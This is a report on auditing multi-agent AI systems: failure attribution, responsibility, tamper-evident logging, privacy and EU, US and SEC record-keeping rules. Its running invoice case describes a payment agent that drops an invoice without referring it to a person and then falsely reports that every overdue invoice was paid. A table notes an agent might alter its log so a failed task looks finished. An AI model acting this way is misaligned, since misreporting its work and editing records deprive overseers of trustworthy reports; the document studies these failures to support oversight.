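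The options matter because a manager who can only approve or cancel may approve a doubtful list to avoid delaying ten other suppliers. With a third option, such as holding one payment or asking the agent a question, approval would be better evidence that the manager agreed with the list. Kuehlewind and Birkholz would also record refusals, and actions that the agent should have referred to a person but didn't. This last kind of entry might be the most important one for the payment agent, because the agent never asked whether it could drop an invoice.

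### Finding the step that caused the failure

Finding the cause of a failure by hand is slow. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collects 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total identifying the responsible agent and step for each failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The labelled failures form Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether a language model can do the same job.

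The benchmark looks for the decisive error. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. An error at step t is decisive if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run corrected at step t) = 0.

If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts. In the invoice case, that would probably be the first agent's treatment of the two invoices as one.

The definition has a weakness, because the corrected run also has correct actions at every later step. Read literally, it would count a harmless slip at step 2 as decisive even if a mistake at step 9 caused the failure, since the correction would fix both. In practice, the experts picked the most serious mistake, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this choice can be subjective.

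Researchers tried three ways of presenting the log to GPT-4o. It correctly named the responsible agent most often when given the whole log at once (53.5% of the time), and the exact step most often when it went through the log step by step (14.2%). On the shorter logs, guessing the step at random would have been right 19% of the time, more often than the whole-log method.

Later results are better. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new set of 220 failures that includes what each agent received as well as what it produced. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on Who&When. The percentages in that paper imply that the tests used 63 short logs and 28 long ones. The table gives the best score in each column, so the two scores in a row may come from different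 methods or models.

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, all logs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, full traces | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, with reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues, short logs | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues, long logs | 82.1% | 39.3% |

Despite this progress, the best model still identified the wrong step in almost half of the short logs and most of the long ones. A firm could use such a tool to decide where to look first, but shouldn't discipline anyone based on its answer. The tool may be more useful across many runs. Even with the original methods, Zhang and colleagues found that the agent blamed most often for the hand-built system's failures was the one that had made decisive errors most often.

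Incomplete logs cause some of the difficulty. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, a developer couldn't reliably find the cause because the logs contain only the agents' outputs. When they removed the inputs and the system description from their own traces, accuracy in identifying the exact step fell from 30% to 17%.

Explicit links between records also appear to help. In Shah and Kathrotia's test with 120 planted faults, tracing backwards through their records found the exact step in 98.3% of cases. This fell to 48.3% without the links showing where each piece of text came from, and to 16.7% with a log of only the tool calls. As with their detection results, the planted faults closely matched the fields in the records.

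The models may also contain more information than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as it read the logs. The classifier found the right step in 47.6% of the short logs, whereas the model named it in at most 14.3% when asked. Some of this gap may come from training, because the classifier, unlike the model, learned from labelled failures.

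Chen and colleagues also define the responsible step differently. They attribute a failure to a later component if it was explicitly assigned to catch the error and missed it, because the run could still have been saved. Zhang and colleagues would blame the first agent for the missed invoice, but if a third agent had been responsible for checking the list against the accounts, Chen and colleagues would blame that agent. Both answers are useful to a developer, which is a good reason to record more than one. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, calls for methods that identify a set of responsible parties and each one's share of the responsibility, instead of a single point of failure.

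### When the identifiers are missing

All these methods need a log that shows which agent did what, but agents' text often ends up in emails and reports without that information. Nian and colleagues describe a partial remedy called implicit execution tracing, which two of them helped to develop. As each agent writes, the system slightly shifts the agent's word choices in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later scan the text for the patterns and estimate which agent wrote each passage.

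In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, the method scored 21.51% to 24.45% on agent-level attribution, compared with 0% to 4.17% for the alternatives. These are two different measures, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The lower scores are also hard to interpret. Picking an agent at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so the method's result would be unimpressive if the measure were simple accuracy. But the alternatives scored well below that range, which suggests that the measure is stricter than simple accuracy.

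The firm would have needed to set this up before the payment run and to have control over how its models choose words. It could then have confirmed that the first agent wrote the message to the manager. The method recovers who wrote the text and in what order the passages appeared, but not who delegated the work to whom. It would be of little use for the transfers, which contain almost no text. Nian and colleagues present it as a fallback, not a substitute for logging.

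### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that even with a complete record, there might be nobody who deserves blame. Andreas Matthias made this argument about machines that learn as they operate in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). In his view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. The makers and users of a learning machine can't predict what it will learn, so they lack that control. It makes no sense to blame the machine either, so nobody is responsible.

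The invoice case fits this argument fairly well. The manager didn't know that the agent had dropped an invoice, and no developer could have predicted that it would confuse these two. The agent's model doesn't learn as it works in the way Matthias had in mind, but its behaviour is still hard to predict in detail.

One argument is that responsibility doesn't require anyone to predict the particular mistake. A firm that lets an agent decide which invoices to pay can foresee that it will sometimes fail to pay a genuine one, just as an employer can foresee that a new clerk will make errors. The firm chose to use the agent and could have required a check on its decisions. This argument seems strong for invoices, where the possible mistakes are familiar, but weaker for new kinds of failure.

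Sven Nyholm (2018) replies that people usually direct and supervise such machines, so they are better understood as collaborators, with the people in charge. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard (2021) argues that existing ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cover these cases. An audit trail supports both replies in practice, because it shows who chose the agent's instructions, who set its limits and who ignored earlier warnings.

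Shah and Kathrotia cite a more recent mathematical analysis of teams of people and agents. Once a team's combined autonomy passes a threshold and its members' interactions form a feedback loop, no rule for assigning responsibility can meet four basic requirements of accountability at once. Audits and oversight can't fix this without limiting the team's autonomy. The payment run mostly moved in one direction, from request to list to approval to transfer, so the result may not apply to it. The result would be more relevant if the agent had learned from each approval which invoices to drop, and the manager had approved lists because earlier ones had been fine.

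### Blaming the person who approved it

The opposite danger is that responsibility falls on someone who doesn't deserve it. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame when an automated system fails, protecting the system and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room indicator showed only that the system had commanded a valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut.

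The manager was in a similar position, since the screen showed the number of payments and the total but not that an invoice was missing. A serious objection to approval logs is that they permanently record a person's agreement, which the firm can later use against that person even if they could not have prevented the error.

The objection holds for the short entry for A-17, which contains only a name and a time. Anyone who read only that entry would probably conclude that the manager had approved the mistake. The fuller record suggests otherwise, because it shows that the screen didn't mention invoice 2292 and that even the list behind it contained no exclusions. Removing the approval from the log would be a poor solution, because the manager would lose the best available defence. The rule that blames a checker for missing an error is fair only if the checker had a real opportunity to catch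 it.

However, a firm could also use a detailed record to make an approval look better informed than it was. Suppose the screen had listed 200 invoices, with the exclusion of invoice 2292 on line 140, and the manager had thirty such lists to approve before lunch. The firm could use the record to prove that the exclusion was on the screen, and argue that the manager should have noticed it.

A practical way to test that argument is to show the same screen to other managers, under the same time pressure, and count how many notice the exclusion. If only two out of twenty do, the approval step was not a working safeguard, and the people who designed it bear more responsibility than the manager who approved. The manager would need to explain missing the exclusion if eighteen of them noticed it. The firm would also have done well to run this test before letting the agent make payments.

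## Protecting the record from alteration and omission

The saved copy of the approval screen can support the manager's defense only if nobody changed it in the three weeks between the payment run and the supplier's complaint. The firm might want to blame the manager, and it runs the server that stores the copy.

### Who might change it

| Party | Possible reason | Useful protection |
|---|---|---|
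| The agent | To make a failed task look finished, or by accident while clearing disk space | A log that none of the agent's tools can write to |
| An intruder | To erase signs of a break-in | Copies on another machine, and signing keys the intruder can't reach |
| The operator (here, the firm) | To shift blame to the manager | A fingerprint of the log that an outsider holds |
| The agent's vendor | To make a fault in the product look like the customer's error | The customer's own record, or an outsider the customer chose |

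A method that protects the record from one party may not protect it from another. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect logs from intruders. An attacker who captures a machine can't read the entries it wrote earlier, or change or destroy them undetected, but can control what it writes from then on.

This approach assumes that whoever runs the log is honest until the break-in. A supplier in a dispute with the firm has no reason to accept that assumption. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, instead treat the log's operator as untrustworthy from the start. They aim to detect tampering because they consider it impractical to stop people from destroying or altering digital records they hold.

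### Append-only storage and hash chains

Append-only storage allows new entries but blocks changes to old ones and their deletion, so it can stop an agent from overwriting its own log. But an administrator may be able to turn off the restriction, edit an entry and then restore the restriction, and nothing in the entries would show this.

A hash chain makes such an edit easier to detect. Each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

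hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the entry, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. The first entry has no predecessor, so developers choose a fixed starting value.

Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, but a simplified rule shows the effect. The hash starts at 0. For each entry, the rule multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the entry, and keeps the last three digits. Suppose someone changes the second entry from 11 to 12 to hide the missing invoice.

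| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Overdue invoices found: 12 | 0 × 7 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2. Invoices on the payment list: 11 | 12 × 7 + 11 = 95 | 12 × 7 + 12 = 96 |
| 3. Payments approved: 11 | 95 × 7 + 11 = 676 | 96 × 7 + 11 = 683 |

A reviewer who recalculates the second hash gets 96, but the log contains 95. If the culprit also replaces 95 with 96, the mismatch moves to the third entry, where the reviewer gets 683 instead of 676. To hide the change, the culprit has to rewrite every later hash too.

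The toy rule is easy to cheat, since changing 11 to 1,011 would leave all the hashes the same. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a replacement that has the same hash.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small store of this kind, a text file with one event per line. Each line contains the previous line's hash and its own SHA-256 hash. The first line has the word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash. A checking program recalculates the whole chain and reports the position of the first mismatch. The prototype doesn't encrypt anything, so a firm that logged sensitive details would have to add encryption and access controls.

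### Signatures

Anyone can calculate a hash, so rewriting the hashes requires no secret. A digital signature is made with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the keyholder signed exactly this text. If the harness signs each hash, an intruder who can write to the file but doesn't have the key can't forge a signed replacement.

A firm that holds its own signing key can rewrite the log and sign it again. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for logging multi-agent systems, therefore keeps the keys in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer meant to prevent other software from accessing them.

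Signing is also the slowest step. In Crosby and Wallach's prototype, it took 83.3% of the processing time for each new entry. The prototype still handled 1,750 entries per second on one processor core. Crosby and Wallach estimated that signing one hash in every 16 would raise the rate to about 17,000 per second. Each signed hash would still cover all the entries before it.

### Merkle trees

To check an old entry against the latest hash in a chain, an auditor needs data on every entry in between. Crosby and Wallach calculate that checking a random entry in a log of 80 million requires sending 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB.

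A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The logger hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. If a, b, c and d are the hashes of four entries, then

root = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d)).

Suppose an auditor already has the root and the firm wants to prove that the second entry is in the log. The firm sends the entry along with two hashes, a and H(c ‖ d). The auditor then:

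1. hashes the entry to get b
2. joins a and b and hashes them
3. joins the result with H(c ‖ d), hashes again and compares the answer with the root.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 16,384 entries needs 14 hashes, because 2¹⁴ = 16,384. At 32 bytes per SHA-256 hash, the proof takes 448 bytes, and it doesn't include the text of the other 16,383 entries. For the log of 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach's proofs averaged 3,100 bytes, including some labels for searching.

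This kind of proof shows that an entry is in one version of the log, but the operator might have shown an auditor a different version last week. Crosby and Wallach's tree can also produce a short proof that an older root and a newer one agree on all the entries they share. Auditors should also compare the roots they receive with one another, since the operator could be keeping a separate log for each auditor.

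These protections work only if somebody checks the roots. If the operator knows that nobody will ever ask about a particular root, it can change the entries under it without being caught. Not every auditor has to check every root, but each root should have some chance of being checked.

### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a log on a scale from 0 to 3. This is what an administrator at the firm might still be able to do at each level:

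| Level | Protection | How the administrator could change an entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Edit it |
| 1 | Append-only | Get around the storage restriction, then edit it |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Edit it and recalculate all later hashes |
| 3 | Signed | Do the same and sign again, if the administrator has the key |

Only two of the earlier approaches that Nian and colleagues reviewed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. Their own group's tool, Aegis, reaches level 3.

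The scale can be misleading when the operator is the suspect. If the firm has the signing key and the only copy of the log, a level 3 log gives the supplier little assurance. A level 1 log held by an outside storage company could give more if the firm cannot change it. A firm that reports its level should also report who controls the keys and the copies.

### An outside witness

An operator who controls a log can also shorten it. If someone deletes the last of the toy log's three entries, the remaining two still form a valid chain that ends in 95. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for biological design, notes that every hash chain has this weakness, so a cut-off log looks the same as one that was always shorter.

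Ojewale and colleagues claim that recalculating the chain can confirm that nobody has truncated the log. That claim is too strong when the operator holds the only copy of the log. Their wider design addresses this by registering the log's hashes with an outside service.

Such an outsider is often called a witness. At regular intervals, it stores the number of entries and the latest hash, without needing to see the invoices. If a witness had stored "3 entries, 676", the shortened log would not match the count, and the rewritten log, which ends in 683, would not match the hash.

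Halo-record, an open-source recorder for AI agents by Brian Kuan, works this way. Help Net Security's August 2026 article *Halo-record* reports that Kuan plans to fund the project with a hosted witness service, so he stands to gain if firms decide they need one. But other developers agree with him that a log is weak if its operator controls it. *AuditWeave* (2026) acknowledges that its chain can't expose someone who controls the storage and recalculates the whole chain, and leaves outside anchoring to future work.

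Instead of Kuan's service, the firm could use a trusted timestamping service or a public append-only log, like those that record the security certificates that browsers check. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) cites both as models. The firm could also email the two numbers to its accountants every evening. A witness run by the firm itself wouldn't reassure anyone outside the firm.

In an individual draft submitted to the IETF, witnesses also check that each new root is consistent with earlier ones, then countersign it and publish the countersignature where the log's operator can't change it.

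The firm can still alter an entry between the witness's visits. If the witness collects its numbers at midnight, the firm has more than thirteen hours to rewrite the entry for a transfer made at 10:42. A witness also can't detect that an entry was never written. PyPI's *halo-record* page mentions this problem but presents the witness as the way to prove that a log is complete, which overstates what the two numbers can prove.

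### Events that nobody logged

Financial auditors distinguish occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the record includes every event). *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies this distinction to agents and argues that testing completeness requires a record that the agent doesn't write.

Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose policy requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment. The agent keeps its own log, an authorisation server records the approvals, and a mail gateway records every email that leaves the firm. The gateway's log shows that the agent sent a document to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the server has no approval that covers the email.

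That email disproves the claim that the agent followed the policy all month, provided the server's log is complete. Proving the claim would require a gateway log that includes every external email and a matching approval for each one. For another email in the example, the server's log for the relevant hour disappeared during a storage migration, so an auditor can't decide either way.

For the payment agent, the bank's records could serve the same purpose as the gateway and reveal transfers missing from the log. The firm should also check that every transfer in the log appears on the bank's statement, because if one doesn't, either the payment failed or the entry is false.

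Neither comparison would reveal the unpaid invoice, but the supplier's statement of account would list invoice 2292 as unpaid. Each outside party records only its own dealings with the firm, so which record to check depends on the omission the firm wants to find.

The same approach can test a harness. In *Hearsay* (2026), a separate process keeps a ledger of every request that the harness sends to the model and every reply. A program then compares the harness's own record with this ledger to find text that was left out or added. The comparison uses fixed rules because giving readers the ledger didn't help them answer questions about the run. Each type of record needs its own rule of 15 to 26 lines of code, plus a short list of exceptions for text that a harness may legitimately add.

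Sequence numbers can expose some omissions without a second record. HANSARD numbers the events on each channel, such as tool calls or messages between agents. If the log goes from 56 to 58, a reviewer knows something is missing. An action taken through a route the recorder doesn't cover gets no number, so it leaves no gap.

Entries can also disappear without any attacker. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test in which several processes wrote to one log at once. With two writers, 9.66% of the records vanished without an error message, and with eight, 31.32% did. A firm with several payment agents sharing a log could lose entries the same way. It would be safer to have one process write all the entries and number each one when it arrives.

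### False statements with valid signatures

If the harness signed the first agent's false message that it had paid all overdue invoices, the signature would remain valid after the supplier complained. The signature would prove that the agent sent the message, which could be useful evidence, but not that the invoices had been paid.

AuditWeave assumes that the software records events honestly and doesn't check whether the records are true. Crosby and Wallach accept that someone could put garbage into their log, and promise only that nobody can secretly remove or change entries later. The log should therefore distinguish what the harness observed, such as the bank's reply, from what the agent claimed. Otherwise, a reviewer who sees "signed and verified" beside both could easily give them equal weight.

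### Personal data and secrets

The trace of the payment run might contain the supplier's bank details, the manager's messages, the finance director's note about cash, and a password that a tool returned by mistake. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records can conflict with the principle in European data protection law of collecting as little personal data as possible. They suggest several remedies but haven't established which would preserve enough evidence for an audit.

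If the firm erases someone's data from a chained entry at their request, the entry no longer matches its hash, just as if someone had tampered with it. The usual solution is to store the text separately and put only its hash in the chain, so that the firm can delete the text without breaking the chain.

| Method | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction before storage | The sensitive text never enters the log | The firm may remove evidence it later needs, or miss sensitive text |
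| Encryption with deletable keys | The firm can keep the full text for a limited time | Copies that someone has already decrypted remain readable |
| Tiered access | Most reviewers see only what they need | The sensitive text still exists |

Redaction is the hardest form of omission to reverse. Halo-record stores hashes of the data sent to tools and a summary, which it redacts by looking for patterns typical of secrets and personal data. The PyPI page claims that such data stays out of the record "by construction", but a pattern that recognises a card number would probably miss the personal data in "Anna is off sick, so approve this yourself". If redaction had removed the text on the approval screen, the manager would have lost the evidence that the screen didn't mention invoice 2292.

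Encryption lets a firm record an entry's contents now and decide later whether to disclose them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts the contents by default and lets the firm disclose them one entry at a time. *aiAuthZ* (2026) clears the encrypted text when the retention period ends, but keeps the row and adds an entry recording the erasure. The hash chain still verifies because its hashes cover the recorded decision and a hash of the content, not the encrypted text.

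A firm could instead delete the key, which would also make encrypted backups unreadable. It would need a separate key for each run or person, since deleting a single shared key would make the whole log unreadable.

Until logs are deleted, tiered access can limit who reads them. Ojewale and colleagues suggest keeping hashes and redacted summaries in the main trail, with links to fuller logs that fewer people can open. A reviewer might see the times and amounts of the payments, while only an investigator could read the manager's messages. Ojewale and colleagues also want firms to record who looks at the logs, and warn against using logging as an excuse to monitor workers.

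### What a leftover hash can reveal

After the firm deletes a text, the hash that remains can still reveal it if there are few enough possible texts to try them all. For example, a payment of up to €10,000 has only a million possible amounts, counting every cent, and an ordinary computer could hash all of them within seconds and find the match. Someone with a staff list could identify a hashed name in the same way.

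To prevent this, the harness can add a long random number to the text before hashing it, and delete the number when it deletes the text. Nobody could then test a guess against the hash. The firm has to keep the number secret until it is deleted, but give it to any auditor who needs to check the original text.

### Deleting old entries

Crosby and Wallach's tree lets a firm delete whole entries once they are old enough and still prove that it deleted nothing else. Each entry has a label, and each branch of the tree summarises the labels below it.

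For example, each entry's label could be the date until which the firm must keep it, and each branch could show the latest date among its entries. Once that date has passed, the firm can delete everything on the branch except the branch's hash and date. An auditor can use these to check that the firm no longer had to keep any of the deleted entries.

In one test, Crosby and Wallach deleted every entry in a log except those from one computer. The remaining 1.92% of entries, with the hashes needed for the proofs, took up 2.29% of the original space. But the firm must choose the type of label when it starts the log, and finish any audit that depends on the old entries before deleting them. If the harness dates an entry too early, its deletion will look legitimate.

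The law sets some retention periods, but the firm also has to consider how long it takes to discover mistakes. If it had deleted the agents' messages after two weeks, they would have been gone for a week when the supplier complained. The firm could keep the approvals, amounts and hashes, which contain less personal data, for longer than the messages. Deleting its own copy or key does not affect copies that the model's provider, the bank or a monitoring service may hold, so the firm needs to check how long each one keeps the data.

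## What laws and standards require

The firm in the invoice case probably has no duty under the European Union's AI Act to keep the trace of its payment run. The Act's logging rules cover only AI systems it classifies as high-risk, and paying suppliers isn't on its list of high-risk uses. Accounting and tax law would normally make the firm keep the invoices and payment records, but these wouldn't show what the agent had assumed or what the manager had seen.

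### When an agent counts as high-risk

The Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider intends, whether or not the system is an agent. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The examples in this table come from The National Law Review.

| Group | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | Employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
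| AI in products that EU safety law already covers (Annex I) | Medical devices, machinery | 2 August 2028 |

If the firm used its payment agent to rank job applicants, it could become the provider under Article 25, with all of a provider's duties, because it would be putting a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task in an Annex III area, but not if they profile people.

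Both dates are new. The Act originally set a general application date of 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before that date. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the change.

Systems already on the market have a grace period. In the 2024 text, they came under the rules only if their design later changed significantly. Replacing an agent's underlying model might count as such a change, so the grace period could be short.

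### Automatic logging

Under Article 12, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 12*. The full text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives three purposes that the recorded events have to serve:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
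- helping the provider monitor the system after its release
- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, monitor its operation.

The appliedAI Institute points out that the Act doesn't specify which data to log for these purposes. The Act sets a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. This list doesn't cover an agent that rejects job applicants, so Article 12 doesn't expressly require its log to identify whoever approved the rejections.

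Article 12 doesn't mention assumptions or confidence, so a provider could plausibly claim to comply by logging only inputs, outputs and errors. A regulator could argue, however, that an unchecked assumption is relevant to risk. For example, an agent might reject an applicant because it assumes a two-year gap in a CV means unemployment, when the applicant was caring for a parent.

Other articles determine who keeps the records:

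| Article | Who | What | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Provider | Technical documentation | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| 19 | Provider | Automatic logs under its control | A suitable period, at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Automatic logs under its control | A suitable period, at least six months |

Other laws, particularly data protection laws, can change the six-month minimum. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

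Keeping logs for six months would have been long enough for the unpaid invoice, but not for an error that the firm's accountants found at the end of the year. The words "under its control" also matter for agents, because a deployer that rents an agent may control only the log of its own harness, while the provider has the model's inputs and outputs. If a third company runs a subagent and keeps that agent's log, it is less clear that either duty covers that log.

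The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of most provider and deployer duties once those duties apply. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

### Human oversight and documentation

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid over-relying on it, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

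An approval screen that shows only a count and a total would probably fall short of this standard, because the manager couldn't tell from it whether to override anything. But Article 14 doesn't expressly require a log of what the overseer saw, so a firm could redesign its screen to comply and still be unable to prove a year later what the screen showed.

The documentation rules come closer to covering assumptions. Annex IV requires the provider to describe the system's main design choices and the reasons and assumptions behind them. The provider must also document the system's accuracy, and the responsible people must date and sign the test reports.

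But this documentation covers the system in general. If the payment agent were high-risk, the provider might have to document a design assumption that suppliers never send two invoices for the same amount, but it wouldn't have to record that the agent treated invoices 2291 and 2292 as the same bill, or that it was 90% sure.

### Technical standards

The Act leaves much of the technical detail to European standards, which companies don't have to follow. But according to the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, once a harmonised standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, systems developed in accordance with it are legally presumed to conform to the Act. A provider that uses its own method has to show that the method meets the Act's requirements.

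The first standard written to support the Act, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. It covers quality management at companies that provide AI systems, according to *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) by CEN-CENELEC, the two European standards bodies responsible for it. The logging standards are at an earlier stage of development.

The European draft standard, prEN 18229-1, went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) warns that the draft may change and isn't yet a European Standard. The draft largely follows Article 12, with sections on events that reveal risks, events that suggest a substantial modification, and events for monitoring. It also covers how logs are stored, retained and protected. Its section on the people involved in reviewing results applies only to remote biometric identification.

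VDE, a German engineering association, says the draft distinguishes changes inside a system from changes around it. For example, a fall in an agent's accuracy would be an internal change, and a new group of users would be an external one. The provider uses risk management to decide which events to log, and the draft's table of contents includes "continual reassessment" of that choice.

The draft relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for part of its content. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* says the standard covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard provides the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the Act.

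ISO/IEC 24970 reached the final draft stage in spring 2026, and StandICT.eu still listed it at that stage in September. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gave June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European version. If that date holds, providers of Annex III systems will have less than six months between publication and the start of their duties, and many will have to design their logs from drafts.

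### A proposed format for agent logs

Neither standard is specific to agents, but *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a record format for them. Each record has eleven mandatory fields, including the time, the agent's identifier and version, the type of action, the outcome and a hash of the previous record. The seven types of action are a tool call, a tool's response, a decision, a delegation, an escalation to a person or higher authority, an error, and a change in the agent's state.

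Like the delegation-audit draft described earlier, this is a non-binding Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF. Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, submitted it as an individual and marked it as intended for the standards track. That label shows the author's aim and doesn't mean the IETF has adopted the proposal. Version 00, dated 29 March 2026, expired on 29 September.

The draft presents itself as a way to comply with the AI Act, but it misdescribes the Act in several places:

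| Sharif's account | The law in force |
|---|---|
| Article 12(2) requires logs to conform to recognised standards | Article 12(2) lists the three purposes of logging and doesn't mention standards |
| Article 12(1) sets the six-month minimum for keeping logs | Articles 19 and 26(6) set it |
| High-risk systems must record each period of use and the reference database | Article 12(3) requires this only for remote biometric identification |
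| The Act applies in full from 2 August 2026 | High-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The first error may come from the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, which required logs to conform to recognised standards or common specifications. The final version dropped this requirement. The mistake could lead a firm to think the law obliges it to adopt a recognised format. The error about the date is more excusable because August 2026 was still the general deadline when Sharif wrote the draft, although the rules for AI in regulated products were already due to apply a year later.

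The format would also have been of limited use in the invoice case. To protect privacy, it replaces a tool call's arguments with a hash and bans raw inputs and outputs from the audit record. A reviewer would see that the agent had called "make transfer" but not the payee, amount or invoice number. The draft allows a firm to keep the full data in a separate system linked to the record, but does not require it.

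The agent's choice to leave out invoice 2292 could have gone into a decision record, which has optional fields for a confidence score and the number of alternatives considered. In Sharif's example of a £500 payment, the record lists a confidence of 0.97 and a count of two alternatives. It doesn't identify the alternatives or the claim that the 0.97 refers to, so nobody could later mark the claim true or false. The format has no field for assumptions.

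An escalation record could show that the agent asked the manager for approval and include a hash of the context the agent supplied. But the format has no action type for the manager's answer. Its field for human involvement covers only interventions and overrides, and Sharif recommends using a role or pseudonym instead of the person's name. The £500 example also contains no response from the payment service, only an entry marking the transfer call as a success before the session closes.

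### Guidance from the United States and Singapore

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that organisations monitor AI systems in use and document who is responsible for managing their risks. It also recommends documenting assumptions about a system's purposes, uses and risks, and reporting test results with measures of uncertainty. As in the EU's Annex IV, these assumptions and uncertainties concern the system in general, not individual decisions.

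Control AU-3 in NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, requires audit records to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source and outcome, and the identity of any people or other entities associated with it. US federal agencies must apply the catalogue's controls to their information systems, including any agents that run on them, at a level that suits the risk. Private firms can adopt the catalogue voluntarily.

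In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents. The centre sought public comments on how agents could keep tamper-resistant logs of their actions and intentions, and how to tie those actions to a person's authorisation. The questions were for a possible project, so the paper imposes no duties.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's powers in advance, decide which actions need a person's approval, and monitor agents after deployment. It emphasises keeping people accountable, which would give a firm a reason to record who approved what, but it is voluntary and creates no legal duty to do so.

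### Record-keeping rules for brokers

US rules for broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, show what an older and more detailed regime requires. Under Rule 17a-3 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a broker has to keep a memorandum of every customer order. The memorandum must contain:

- the terms of the order, and any change or cancellation
- the customer's account
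- the times when the firm received and entered the order
- the price, if the trade went through
- the people responsible for the account and, in most cases, whoever accepted the order.

The duty covers orders the firm never executed. The firm must also mark any order it placed at its own discretion. A similar rule for payment agents would have required an entry for each overdue invoice, paid or not. The entry for invoice 2292 would have shown that nobody paid it and that the agent had decided this without an instruction.

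Rule 17a-4 requires firms to keep order memoranda for three years and their main ledgers for six. For electronic records, firms can either use storage that prevents overwriting and erasure or keep a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion. The trail must show who made each one and contain enough information to recreate the original record.

The SEC enforces these rules. In September 2022, it announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 financial firms whose staff had discussed business in text messages that the firms didn't preserve. Much of the evidence was missing because staff had used channels that the firms' recording systems didn't cover, which can happen with agents too.

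But even these rules don't require a broker to log how confident it was in a trade. This table compares what the instruments require or, if they are voluntary, recommend:

| Instrument | Force | Actions | Assumptions | Uncertainty | Responsible people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding for high-risk systems from the 2027 and 2028 dates | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Design assumptions only | Accuracy of the system as a whole | In logs, only for remote biometric identification |
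| prEN 18229-1 | Voluntary, unfinished | Events chosen through risk management | No section in the draft's contents | No section in the draft's contents | Reviewers in remote biometric identification |
| Sharif's draft | Voluntary, expired | Yes, with arguments hashed | No field | Optional score | Optional role or pseudonym |
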